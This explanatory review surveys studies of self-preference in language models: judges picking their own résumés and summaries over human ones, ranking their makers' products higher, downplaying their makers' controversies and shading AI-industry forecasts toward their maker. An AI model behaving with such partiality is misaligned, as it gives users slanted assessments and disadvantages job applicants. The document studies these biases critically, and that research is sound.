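The first term is the chance that the model picks its own summary when the measured features are equal, and the second is the chance that it picks the other one. GPT-4o's bias of 82% therefore means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The bias was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models, 28% for Mistral-7B and 11.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

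Such features measure quality imperfectly, since a dull summary can have the right length and vocabulary. As a second control, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people to judge a sample of pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B still consistently chose their own summaries, even where these people thought the human-written one was better.

The preference mostly disappeared when the other summary also came from a model. After the regression adjustment, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over Llama's and 12% over GPT-4o's. Llama showed little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. When quality was measured by human judgements, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. The paper's abstract describes a consistent preference for a model's own résumés over both human and other models' versions, but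 the results support this only for the human versions.

A model's preference for its own text could harm job applicants. Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each simulation, a model chose four candidates to interview from ten résumés, five written by people and five by the model itself. The model's own résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those written by people, depending on the occupation.

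Xu and colleagues think that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them, and tested two remedies based on this idea. One was to tell the model to ignore who wrote the résumés and judge only their quality. This cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. The instruction may have worked by changing what the model looked for in a summary, so the drop is not clear evidence that models recognise their own summaries.

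Adding two small Llama models as judges and taking a majority vote cut the bias to between 23% and 30%. Much of this reduction would occur even if the two extra judges picked at random. They would outvote the main model only when both disagreed with it, a quarter of the time, which would halve any bias, whatever its cause. GPT-4o's bias would fall from 82% to 41%.

### The model's maker

When users ask which AI product to use, a model has to rank its own maker's products against competitors'. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with questions about coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and other uses, and compared their rankings with benchmark results. All three companies' models promoted their own company's products, OpenAI's most of all. On average, the models ranked these products 0.2 positions higher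 than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. An excess this small could partly reflect merits that benchmarks miss, such as price or ease of use.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 prompts to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies compared with other companies', but no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

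Partiality in that study is scored from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about every other company, so no usable model would come close. xAI's score was 0.15. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended the behaviour, caused it by accident, or did neither.

Labels alone can also lead a model to favour its maker. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade answers in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude 3 Opus than to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling them to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

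### Giving a model another model's identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that a model's preference for its maker often switches to another company when the model is told it has a different identity. If the preference came only from flattering text the model had learned about its maker, it should stay the same whatever the model is told about itself.

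The researchers' main test was a word-association task. They gave the model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of positive and negative words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured their own names when tested on the public websites. GPT-4o showed no such preference when tested through the programming interface.

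This was probably because the website's hidden instructions identified the model as ChatGPT, while the programming interface did not. Without that information, GPT-4o answered that it was Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude it was. The researchers could therefore assign it a true or false identity with one line in the prompt. The table shows how this affected its word choices and its seven-point ratings of two imaginary products.

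| Identity given to GPT-4o | Word choices favouring GPT over Gemini | Word choices favouring OpenAI over Google | Security software: GPT version minus Gemini version | Medical chatbot: GPT version minus Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 98% | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Gemini | 0.2% | 10% | −0.28 | −0.55 |

When told that it was Gemini, GPT-4o favoured Gemini, Google and the products that ran on Gemini. When told that it was Kingo, an invented model, it favoured Kingo and Kingo's invented maker, a preference that familiarity with the name can't explain.

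The reversal was incomplete for some models and subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the name Gemini over GPT in 99% of word choices under its true identity and in 56% when told it was GPT. GPT-4o favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman even as ChatGPT, though by less than as Gemini. Gemini rated a medical chatbot running on Claude as safer than one running on Gemini, whether it was told it was Gemini or Claude.

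The percentages also exaggerate the strength of the preference. The word task forces a choice between two names, so a slight preference can determine the choice for nearly every word. The product ratings, which allow small differences, seldom moved by more than half a point out of seven.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether the models were only playing a part. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results, but this is a weak test, because a model playing the part of ChatGPT can also fail to be neutral. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4o and Gemini also paired positive words with "me" rather than "them" when the prompt gave them no identity. A line such as "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough to cause one.

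### Familiar style and the idea of a self

None of these experiments shows that a model has a sense of self, and Lehr and colleagues expressly deny that their results imply sentience. A simpler explanation is that models give higher scores to text that resembles what they would write. Researchers measure this familiarity by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

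perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is lower for familiar text, which usually includes the model's own.

Familiarity could explain why models choose model-written product descriptions and résumés, including those by other models, since language models write in similar ways. But it doesn't seem to explain everything. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others in the same range of perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. In the most familiar quarter of outputs, the self-preference index was still 1.48 for coding tasks but only 1.03 for health questions, where anything above 1 indicates self-preference. Each range still contains more and less familiar texts, so familiarity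 may also explain part of the remaining preference.

The same study found stronger self-preference when models recognised an output as their own, with an index of 1.88 for coding. A model can recognise unlabelled text only by its features, so it is hard to tell whether the stronger preference comes from recognition or from a preference for those features.

A study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), gives another reason to doubt that judges need to recognise their own text to favour it. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Judges favoured answers from related models by the same developer about as much as their own. If recognition caused the bias, naming the model behind each answer should have increased it, but naming reduced it by about 8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites related research in which judges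 favoured models that behave like them. Judges may apply the same standards when they score answers as when they write them.

Style can't explain a change in scores when only the label changes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own items an average of 5.16 when the label was correct and 4.60 when it named another model. In a separate experiment, judges evaluated selections that carried no stylistic traces of who had made them. They scored their own selections higher, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity.

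Familiar style and shared standards may be enough to explain a model's preference for its own unlabelled text, but the effects of names and labels require an association between "me" and "good". Models could have learned this association from people, who tend to write favourably about themselves and their groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the group called "we", so the bias can arise before post-training.

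### From the model itself to AI in general

A model's preference for its own prose can't directly affect its estimate of a machine-learning engineer's salary, because estimating a salary doesn't involve judging text. Self-preference could raise a model's ratings of AI as a subject only if the model treated "AI" as a category that includes itself, favoured what it identifies with, and changed its answer as a result.

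There is good evidence that models favour what they identify with, at least when the prompt supplies a name. There is also some evidence that this affects practical answers, because GPT-4o's product ratings in the identity experiment followed the name it had been given. But those ratings compared one AI product with another, so a preference for AI in general would not explain the rival product's lower ratings.

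None of these studies tested whether models treat "AI" as including themselves, which is the weakest part of the argument. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o paired "GPT" with words such as "I" and "mine" in 98% of cases. Researchers could run the same test with "artificial intelligence" and another technology in place of the two model names. Models often rate work lower when it is labelled as AI, which suggests that the result might be less clear.

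Betley and colleagues came closest to testing the whole argument. In one experiment, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop. The company's name should not affect a forecast about the whole industry, but Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. In a second experiment, the user shows the model a tweet that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely it is that any company will reach artificial general intelligence with such models. The choice of company again affected Claude's answers, in Anthropic's favour.

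These results show that a preference for a maker can affect a forecast about AI. But GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes Claude look worse in comparison. The experiments measure how Claude's forecast changes when the user names Anthropic rather than another AI company, so they can't show whether the forecast is too optimistic when the user names no company, as in most questions about careers or the benefits of AI.

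Trabelsi and colleagues ask whether models elevate "the domain that produced them", but their experiments never varied the model's identity. Combining their results with Finke and Casper's gives a rough check, since both studies cover models from the same seven companies. The extra salary error for AI jobs was between 7.4 and 18.9 points for the four companies whose models played down their makers' controversies, and between 4.6 and 5.9 points for Google, Meta and Alibaba. If the companies' order were random, those four would have the four largest errors one time in 35.

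That is slight evidence for the self-preference account. The recommendations showed the opposite pattern, with AI in 75% of lists from the four companies' models and 79% from the others, and the two groups' estimates of degrees overlapped. With three measures, the probability that at least one would completely separate the groups in the expected direction by chance is about one in 12. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek also began as AI companies, unlike the other three, so another difference in how they train their models could explain the result.

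The experiment with the invented model Kingo suggests a better test. Researchers could tell a model that it belongs to an invented class of machine, describe the class neutrally, and ask how useful such machines will be. Another copy would get the same description and question without being told that it belonged to the class. If the first copy gave a higher rating, this would show that self-preference can extend from a name to a whole category, without any influence from existing writing about AI.
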